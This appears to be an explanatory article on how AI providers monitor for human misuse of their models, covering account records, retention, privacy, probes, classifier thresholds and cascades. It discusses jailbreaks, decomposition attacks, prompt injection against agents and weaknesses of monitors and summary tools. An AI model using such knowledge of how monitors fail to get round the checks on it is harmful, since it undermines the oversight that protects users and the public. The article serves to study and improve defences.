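# Monitoring for misuse of AI models: watching users, deployments and data versus reading model internals

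## What misuse monitoring watches and how its accuracy is measured

Misuse monitoring means detecting when a person or organisation uses an AI model to cause or prepare serious harm, such as network break-ins, weapons development, fraud, spying or violence. The companies that run the most capable models, known as frontier models, do most of this work because users' requests arrive on their computers. Software checks some requests and replies immediately and can block them. Later checks use records of who asked for what. Nearly all of this monitoring relies on evidence outside the model: the text that goes in and out, the account's history, and the behaviour of programs that customers build. A newer, less common approach is to read the model's internals, the numbers (called activations) that it computes between reading a request and replying.

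### Why providers monitor models that already refuse

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training does not always work, so a second safeguard can help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two training methods. Developers give the model example refusals to imitate, or pairs of answers with the harmless one labelled as better. The effect seems to be shallow, since most of it comes from changes to the first few word fragments of a reply. Users have found many phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past it. Shah and colleagues doubt that more training will fully solve the problem. Image classifiers have had a similar weakness for a decade, and after more than 9,000 papers, an attacker with full access to one can still fool it easily.

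Refusals have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports much better resistance to jailbreaks than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes this resistance as one layer of its defences. Its live service adds classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, partly because attackers can try again. In one OpenAI test, an attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds harmful help on every one. Suppose a model refuses 99% of attempts, each independent of the others. After 300 attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of having succeeded at least once, but a provider that watches the account can step in long before that.

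A refusal also depends only on the current conversation. Much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm, and a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless (decomposition). In such cases, each conversation may contain nothing that a well-trained model would refuse.

A refusal alone has no consequences for the user, who can keep trying. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how, with monitoring, a provider can warn a user whose requests are repeatedly blocked, temporarily reduce their access or ban them. OpenAI has now also trained its model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Without some knowledge of the user, a provider would have to be equally strict with everyone, and overly strict models decline ordinary medical questions. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*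 describes monitors that run across all products with frontier models, block replies that look unsafe and trigger an automated review, with human reviewers called in where necessary.

### Where a defender can look

The narrowest monitoring examines a single exchange, which is one request to a model and the model's reply. The company that runs the model can read the exchange and the earlier turns of the conversation. In principle, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models can too. Both companies see the full content but little context. A question about a flaw in a web server reads much the same whether the server's owner or an attacker asks it.

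Account data supplies some of that context, including what the customer asked last week, how much they use the service, from where, and under what name. Both providers and hosting platforms can examine it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that cloud vendors already sell, found that all four vendors it examined identify their customers and keep logs traceable to them, in varying depth. But OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, and some customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their exchanges at all. An account may also belong to a business that passes on requests from thousands of people, in which case the business, rather than the provider, knows who those people are.

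That makes the deployed application a third place to look. The company that built the application or runs the agent is usually best placed to monitor it. An agent is a model that works in a loop and takes actions through software tools, and the company can record which files it opened, which messages it sent and what happened next. The model's developer may see none of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer Cohere as saying that it monitors for abuse where it has "direct visibility", and that it works with customers who deploy its models privately so that they understand their own responsibility for monitoring. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer cannot see use unless the user grants access.

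The cloud company that hosts an application can also see some of the activity on it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers three things the company might watch: customers' identities, the content of a targeted subset of activity, and patterns in the use of computing power. Each has problems. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules, and it is uncertain whether harmful work, such as searching for software vulnerabilities, uses enough computing power to stand out from ordinary heavy use.

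Some harmful projects also need data that is not freely available, such as sensitive biological datasets. The organization or person holding the data can record who applies for it, who downloads it and what purpose they give. The data holder typically knows nothing about an applicant's conversations with a model, and the model provider learns of the data only if the user brings it into a conversation.

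The last place to monitor is inside the model. Only someone who controls the computers running the model can read its activations. They normally use a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. A probe may detect a sign of harmful content that the wording disguises, but it has no access to the customer's name or last month's requests unless someone supplies them separately.

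Shah and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that a misuse detector might use, drawn from several of these places. The request, the reply and the earlier conversation come from the exchange. The user's past use and background come from the account. The detector might also use other users' past use, which matters when several accounts are used in coordination. They add that each further kind of evidence can require more computing, add delay or reduce privacy, so a provider may choose to use only some of them.

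The terminology for monitoring is unsettled. A July 2025 brief on biological misuse from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, uses "system-level" for any safeguard in the deployment environment or application layer that does not change the model's parameters, which includes watching a user's behaviour over months. Shah and colleagues also call monitoring system-level, and include probes in it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the model as one component and everything around it as the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "deployment-time monitoring", which covers screening, internal states and human oversight, and a November 2025 update to the previous edition includes monitoring points down to the hardware.

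The terms used from here on are narrower, because the questions of who can look and what they can find have different answers at each level:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| System-level monitoring | Checking the exchanges and records of a model service, one by one or in bulk |
| User-level monitoring | Judging what one account, or a set of linked accounts, does over time |
| Deployment-level monitoring | Watching the application, agent or computer in which a model runs, and its effects outside |
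| Reading model internals | Examining the activations a model computes before it replies |

Access to sensitive data is a separate matter, since the people who control it often have no connection with the model service.

### How the idea developed

Researchers proposed monitoring AI services for misuse before chatbots made it urgent. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues suggested that cloud companies look for misuse among the customers of their ready-made AI services. Their running example was face recognition. A customer who sends requests at a very high rate, or images containing a great many faces, might be running mass surveillance, and one who repeatedly tries to identify the same person might be tracking them. To catch risks nobody had foreseen, the provider could compare a customer's behaviour with that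 customer's past or with other customers' behaviour, much as security teams look for odd traffic on a network. Providers already had some of the necessary data because they billed by the request.

Javadi and colleagues cautioned that such signs would often indicate misuse but would not prove it. They also found that European data protection law would probably require explicit consent before a provider processed the most sensitive personal data, which might appear in customers' images. But the provider could hardly find the people whose consent it needed without processing the data first. Liability law could also discourage monitoring, because a provider that learned of illegal activity would have to act on it and might therefore prefer to "play dumb".

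By 2023 the services being monitored were general-purpose language models, and monitoring had become one of several safeguards against misuse. Clifford's survey for policymakers, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers six techniques: fine-tuning, filters, choosing the safest of several draft replies, standing instructions to the model, removing harmful training data, and restricting users caught through monitoring. He judged none of them wholly reliable, noting that GPT-4 was jailbroken within 24 hours of release, after six months of safety work.

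Because no single technique was reliable enough alone, developers began using several in layers. Shah and colleagues describe a range of detectors, from probes that need almost no computing power, through classifiers and general language models instructed to look for harm, to human reviewers. A check that uses few resources can cover all traffic and pass doubtful cases to one that uses more. Layering is meant to help because different methods tend to fail on different cases. The extent to which they do has to be measured, and in 2025 Shah and colleagues could cite research on combining methods but no measurement of the benefit. A Frontier Model Forum report on safeguards for frontier models describes a similar arrangement and pairs it with responses ranging from blocking a reply, through ending a session and human review, to contacting the police in severe cases.

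Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their statement treats user monitoring as a separate topic. It describes such monitoring as a way to find both malicious users and vulnerable ones, whom a system might harm psychologically, and as a key part of "know-your-customer" checks like those banks carry out. The group considered this harder than spotting unsafe chats, because some people who make alarming requests are testing the safeguards for good reasons, while determined attackers disguise their requests or spread them over several accounts. They listed finding risky behaviour with a low false positive rate as one of the open research problems.

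There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare one developer's with another's, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The basic measures of accuracy, however, are standard and come from statistics and medical testing.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of real misuse that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless use that it flags by mistake. Both describe the monitor's behaviour on cases whose true nature is already known. The person who has to act on a flag faces a different question, which is how likely this flag is to be right. The answer is the precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all use that is misuse:

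precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the fraction of all use that is both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the fraction that is harmless and flagged, so it covers all flagged use. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of detecting hidden intentions in language models, derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and finds that precision collapses once only 5% of cases are real. The base rate of serious misuse on a popular service is presumably far lower.

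A hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Malicious accounts | Harmless accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The precision is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged customers have done nothing wrong. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, finding the 90 misusers takes nearly 1,700 hours. Overall accuracy, the share of accounts the monitor classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anyone would score higher than this one's 99.9%.

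Catching all 100 malicious accounts (perfect recall) would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states the general rule that flags stop being trustworthy once the expected number of innocent people flagged is comparable to the expected number of real targets flagged, and become nearly worthless when it is much larger. In the example, these numbers are 10,000 and 90.

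The other way to improve precision is to raise the base rate by checking fewer people. Among the 10,090 flagged accounts, the base rate is 0.9%, some 900 times that of the whole population. Suppose a second, slower check of these accounts has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 81 malicious accounts and about 100 harmless ones, a precision of roughly 45%. Layered monitoring relies on this calculation, which holds only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Both checks may well flag a security researcher whose questions look like an attacker's.

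Research papers often report a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve). A monitor usually gives each case a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the case is flagged. The AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold and is useful for comparing designs. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. Some records contained prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction reaches the agent through an email or web page. On these cases, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52.

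But the AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUC and still have very low precision when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the precision fell to 0.4%. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks, so a test set with only ordinary harmless cases makes a monitor look more precise than it would be on harder ones.

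Pramod and colleagues deal with the base rate by reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate, which they cap at 10%. This is a sound way to compare monitors, but the cap is high for a mass service, where it could mean a million false flags for every 10 million harmless cases. They also point out that recall doesn't measure timing. A flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker still counts as a catch. On decomposition attacks, all their monitors were poor at placing the flag between the first harmful step and the last.

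In a live service, nobody knows the exact base rate because an unknown amount of misuse goes unnoticed. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with fraudulent calls, recommends giving precision for a range of plausible base rates. It adds that the acceptable precision depends on what follows a flag, so more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to phoning a customer back before a large transfer than when it cuts off a routine call.

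The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per account or per exchange. At 0.1% per account, a monitor wrongly flags one harmless customer in a thousand. At 0.1% per exchange, a harmless customer would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag over 500 exchanges, if errors were independent.

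## Recording use and searching the records for unknown misuse

A monitor can judge each exchange as it arrives without stored records, but a provider needs them to check flagged accounts a second time or to search for misuse that nobody foresaw. Both are limited to the records the provider made and still has.

### What a provider can record

The text of requests and replies is the most useful record because it shows what the user wanted and how much the model helped. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives many examples in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague.

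But misuse can look innocent even when the full text is recorded. Anthropic also describes an app studio that used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps advertised as fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

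Tool calls are the commands an agent issues, for example to run a program or open a file. They show what a user did as well as what they discussed, which matters most in hacking cases. But when a tool runs on the customer's own computer, the files and screenshots it produces may be stored only there, not with the provider.

Account, payment and network data help a provider identify who is using its model. It can record each account's email address, organisation, opening date, payment card and the internet addresses it connects from. Anthropic found one account that had been opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used to reach the model through anonymising servers. Each of these signs is weak evidence alone, since many honest people use privacy-minded email services and hide their location. The data also don't show what the user asked for, but a provider can still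 use them to look for misuse when it has no text of the conversations.

### How long the records last

Thirty days is the commonest period for business customers. It is OpenAI's default, although qualifying organisations can set their own period, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic uses it for organisations on its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* indicates. Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini API gave 55 days. Some records last much longer, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out:

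| Anthropic's records | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Requests and replies, most capable models | at least 30 days, with limited exceptions |
| Jobs submitted in batches | 29 days |
| Conversations flagged by automated safety systems | up to 2 years |
| Activity log for business customers' compliance checks | 6 years |

Zero data retention is available only to some customers. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers. Anthropic's customers request it from the sales team, which enables it separately for each organisation. It is not available on Anthropic's consumer plans, and some features do not support it because they must store data to work. For example, Anthropic keeps the transcript of an agent it hosts until the customer deletes it.

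Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it designates "Covered Models", including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the latest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, added in November. Customers can still use older models with zero data retention.

The company's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one gets through. The whole series is unmistakable, even though each variation may look like a single odd question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also span many sessions.

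Keeping records for a month is enough for some of these cases but not others. In one operation described in Anthropic's misuse report, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. If a project took six months, the records of its start would be deleted before it ended, unless something in the first month caused a flag. Keeping records longer would help with slow projects, but would also mean storing far more material about people who have done nothing wrong.

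### What a provider sees when it keeps no content

A provider can still monitor use under zero data retention, because its computers have to process each request and classifiers can check it at that moment. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, whether or not it stores the content. It also reserves the right to keep flagged conversations even under a zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

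The provider also keeps the customer's account and billing details. What else it keeps varies. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises business buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals. A rise in blocked requests may show that an account deserves attention, but the provider cannot later read the requests that its classifiers let through.

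Both companies have designed systems to fill that gap by separating storing content from searching it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. When they find one, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of the activity but none of the text, and can use this to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer receives the full alert and may share content with OpenAI to appeal.

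Anthropic's equivalent is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. The customer stores the exchanges in its own cloud account under its own keys, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of them. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), a detection produces a "Safety Case" that contains neither requests nor replies. The customer's security team can load it into its usual alert software, then looks up the underlying exchanges itself. While Anthropic phases the system in, it is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

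These designs suit cases where the customer is the victim of the misuse. A bank would want to know that someone had stolen its access key, or that one of its AI agents was breaking into a database. It also has staff with clearance to read the material. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, so the usefulness of a flag depends on the people who review it.

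The designs are weaker when the customer is behind the misuse, because an alert sent to the offender achieves little. This has some practical importance, since Anthropic found a platform for virologists that used zero data retention to hide what its users were asking. OpenAI's signal would at least reach OpenAI, but its staff would then have to decide whether to ban a paying customer based on a category and a severity score, without seeing the evidence.

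### Searching without knowing what to look for

A provider can rerun its existing classifiers on its records, but they find only the kinds of harm that their makers had in mind. Finding other kinds requires an overview of what people are doing. Nobody can read millions of conversations, and reading even a sample intrudes on the people who wrote them. Clifford suggested in 2023 that companies could instead produce reports on broad patterns of misuse without staff examining any individual's data.

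Anthropic built a tool along these lines, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups those that lie close together.
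3. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and description. It also sorts the groups under broader headings.
4. Clio removes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. Only then does an analyst see them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also ran it on a million real conversations. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts' requests were so similar in structure that they stood out as a group. Clio also revealed that the company's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and players'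 questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

The 94% measures how well Clio recovers common topics, not its recall. Recall is likely to be much lower for rare misuse, because a spam network is large and repetitive enough to form a group, while a lone attacker among millions of users probably forms none. The fourth step would also hide a very small group. For safety investigations, authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts, which makes the tool more useful but less private. Anthropic said it did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's output.

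*Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that follows activity over time instead of sorting it by topic. The team developed it when Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A model summarises each session, then reads the summaries together and writes an overview of how the tool is being used, pointing out possible violations. Human reviewers use the overview to decide which sessions to open. The team's example was a click farm, which generates fake traffic for websites. One click on an advertisement is harmless, so a classifier has no reason to flag it, but a summary of a thousand sessions that consist of little else is suspicious. However, each layer of summary discards detail, and if the first layer omits the important feature of a session, a reviewer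 will probably never open that session.

### How private the summaries are

Clio's privacy depends on several precautions that usually work, with no mathematical guarantee behind them. Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. It requires that the output be almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, for a method M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S:

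Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less an observer can learn about any one record. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. Its system groups conversations using a method that adds random noise, then picks out keywords that enough conversations in a group share. The language model that writes the group's description receives only these keywords, so it cannot repeat a private detail from one of the conversations.

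The guarantee of differential privacy conflicts with finding rare misuse. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a report that would mention weapons research with a probability of 0.1% without a certain conversation can mention it with a probability of at most about 0.27% when that conversation is included. A method that reliably drew attention to one dangerous conversation would therefore not be differentially private. Differentially private summaries can show trends and large campaigns, but a provider needs another way to find individuals.

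*Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the weaker precautions, in which someone submits conversations designed to end up in the same group as a target's. The added conversations make the group large enough to escape removal and steer its description towards the target's private details. In tests on artificial medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the medical history in 39% of cases. The attacker has to see the resulting descriptions, so the danger is greatest when a company publishes them or shares them widely.

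### A year of banned accounts

After a ban, a provider can also study its records to learn which signs of danger were informative. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This yielded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

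They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help and the product used, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users as clearly.

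Several more obvious signs were poor guides to an account's risk score. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score. Technical skill did little better, at 0.28, once Guru and colleagues had removed it from the score to avoid circularity. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The product people used did not matter either, although the scoring gave extra points for coding agents. The account with the maximum score belonged to a state-sponsored spying operation that used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, but this operation stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

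A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would therefore rank these accounts badly. Anthropic says it has since extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing signals for long chains of autonomous action.

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to analyse, so it cannot show what undetected attackers do. It also has no harmless accounts for comparison. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, also use lateral movement, and the study does not estimate how many of them a monitor based on its findings would flag. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

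### A sweep by institution

A provider can also search by who the users are. In its account of misuse, Anthropic reports that it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

Like the layered checks described earlier, this kind of search raises the base rate of misuse by looking only where misuse seems more likely, but most of what it turned up was still harmless. Deciding which of the rest were dangerous required judging the content, the institution and the user's behaviour. In the biological cases it describes in detail, Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and said it was not claiming that they intended harm. It banned two of them, who worked on venoms and toxins, for using Claude from regions it does not serve. Its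 biological classifier had let most of their work through by design, because the same research could lead to painkillers.

Anthropic does not say how many accounts the sweep covered or how many relevant projects it missed. A search by institution also depends on users revealing where they work, which people with something to hide may avoid doing. Unlike a search by content, it exposes scientists to scrutiny because of their employer.

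### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, legal troubles and politics, and companies give them trade secrets and clients' files. Almost none of this involves misuse, but monitoring requires the provider to analyse all of it, and retention creates a copy that someone could steal, misuse or demand. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking legitimate questions.

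Some people whose data is recorded and searched never agreed to it. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One customer, an engineer, had pasted in internal code and working passwords from several large companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive this material or that its investigators would examine it.

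European law partly supports this objection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for processing personal data, may collect only what is necessary for its stated purpose, and must delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. Preventing fraud and protecting networks can count as "legitimate interests", for which the company does not need consent but must weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Data about health, religion or political opinions needs a further justification. The problem Javadi and colleagues describe, of having to process data to find out whose consent is required, is even greater for chatbots, because a user may mention any of these subjects at any time.

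The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API. A processor that searches customers' content for its own safety purposes may be acting as a controller, in which case it needs its own legal ground. The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Some bans might count as such decisions. Meaningful human review would avoid that restriction, but it requires a person to read the conversation.

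Privacy law does not always require deletion. For health data covered by the US law HIPAA, Anthropic offers an arrangement based on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers that they do not also need zero data retention.

Providers first reply that retaining records need not mean people read them. Anthropic says its staff cannot read retained conversations on Covered Models by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. The company deletes unflagged data after 30 days and says it does not train models on business customers' data without permission.

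Many regulated businesses found this insufficient because they have their own duties to clients and regulators, and some may not let outsiders see the material at all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the customer-held storage as the result of talks with more than 100 such organisations. It acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but under this arrangement the customer's own staff do that work.

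OpenAI's engineers are looking for technical guarantees to replace promises. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes running safety checks on hardware that encrypts data so that even the computer's operator can't read it, and that can prove which software it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. For instance, an appeal is hard to judge when nobody at the provider can see what the customer did.

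These replies deal well with the question of who may read the records. They do less to meet the objection that a machine analyses everyone's conversations, which remains true under all these arrangements. They also favour large organisations, because a bank can negotiate to hold its own records but a person who asks a consumer chatbot about a medical diagnosis cannot. Anthropic defends its 30-day rule with examples of attacks that only stored records would reveal, but it does not say how much more misuse it catches with the records than without them. A regulator judging whether the intrusion is proportionate would need that figure most.

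## Screening each exchange

A provider can check each exchange as it happens, whether or not it keeps the data afterward. It usually does this with a text classifier, which scores how likely a request or reply is to break a rule. Most of these classifiers are language models, usually much smaller than the model they protect.

### From a written policy to a score

To build a classifier, a developer first writes a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It sets out what to catch and what to allow, in enough detail to separate similar cases, such as a patient's question about a blood test and a request for help with altering a toxin. The developer then needs labelled examples of both kinds. Real misuse is too rare to supply enough, so a language model can write more from the policy. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The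 developer tests the classifier on examples kept out of training, studies its mistakes and revises the examples or the policy.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such revision. The company released Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Over the summer it rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised text and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

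In principle, the right threshold for flagging depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, F the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and M the cost of missing a harmful one, flagging is the better choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful exchange is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should flag any exchange with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. At that threshold, it accepts up to 10,000 false alarms for each additional harmful exchange it catches. Nobody can measure how bad each kind of error is exactly, and a classifier's score is rarely a true probability, so developers try several thresholds on test cases and ordinary traffic and choose a tolerable combination of recall and false positives.

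The formula explains why biology classifiers block so much. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless, because a single serious miss could be catastrophic. The formula also explains why the right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. When Fable 5's classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. This inconveniences the user less than a refusal and much less than a ban, so F is lower and the provider can flag more requests.

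### Requests, replies and replies in progress

A classifier that checks requests can stop a harmful exchange before the main model runs. But the request alone doesn't reliably show how harmful the response would be, because the model sometimes gives a detailed and dangerous answer to a vague request and may simply refuse an alarming one.

Checking the reply avoids the guesswork, since the reply shows what help the model gave. But chatbots display their replies as they produce them, so if a check waits until the reply is finished, the user has already read most of it. One solution is to score the reply repeatedly as it grows and cut it off when the score gets too high.

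Anthropic built classifiers of both kinds in early 2025. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to under 5%, but raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the increase in refusals could amount to 38,000 a day, nearly all of them presumably to harmless users.

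OpenAI uses a variation of this approach with its recent models. A classifier reads the model's activations, and when it fires, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to resume or block it.

It would be natural to expect that checking both the request and the reply catches far more than checking either. OpenAI gives figures in its system card for GPT-5.6 that allow a rough test:

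| Recall on OpenAI's test cases | Requests | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If all three columns describe the same cases, and "overall" counts a case as caught when either check caught it, then the two checks mostly miss the same cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, and in cybersecurity the request check adds less than one percentage point to what the reply check catches alone. This overlap is plausible because an attack on a computer and an authorised test of it can look alike in both the request and the reply.

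### The cascade

The layered checks described earlier form a cascade when applied to single exchanges. A filter that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger model, which blocks what it classifies as harmful, and people review some of the results.

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter passes 1% of all exchanges to a stronger model and has a recall of 95%. The stronger model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

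| | Stronger model alone | Filter, then stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the stronger model reads | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 9 | 8.55 |
| False alerts | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.009% | 0.85% |

The cascade removes 99% of the false alerts but misses about one more case of misuse every two days. It also uses less compute. If the stronger model needs as much compute as the chatbot, screening every exchange with it alone doubles the total. With a filter that needs a hundredth as much, the cascade adds only about 2%.

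More than 99% of the alerts are still false. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours a day, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers. Without the filter, the service would need more than 2,000.

A harmful exchange that the filter drops never reaches the stronger model, so recall for the whole cascade is the product of the two recalls, 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Developers therefore usually set a low threshold for the filter. If the filter sent 5% of exchanges to the stronger model with a recall of 99%, the service would catch 8.9 harmful exchanges a day instead of 8.55, with about 5,000 false alerts instead of 1,000.

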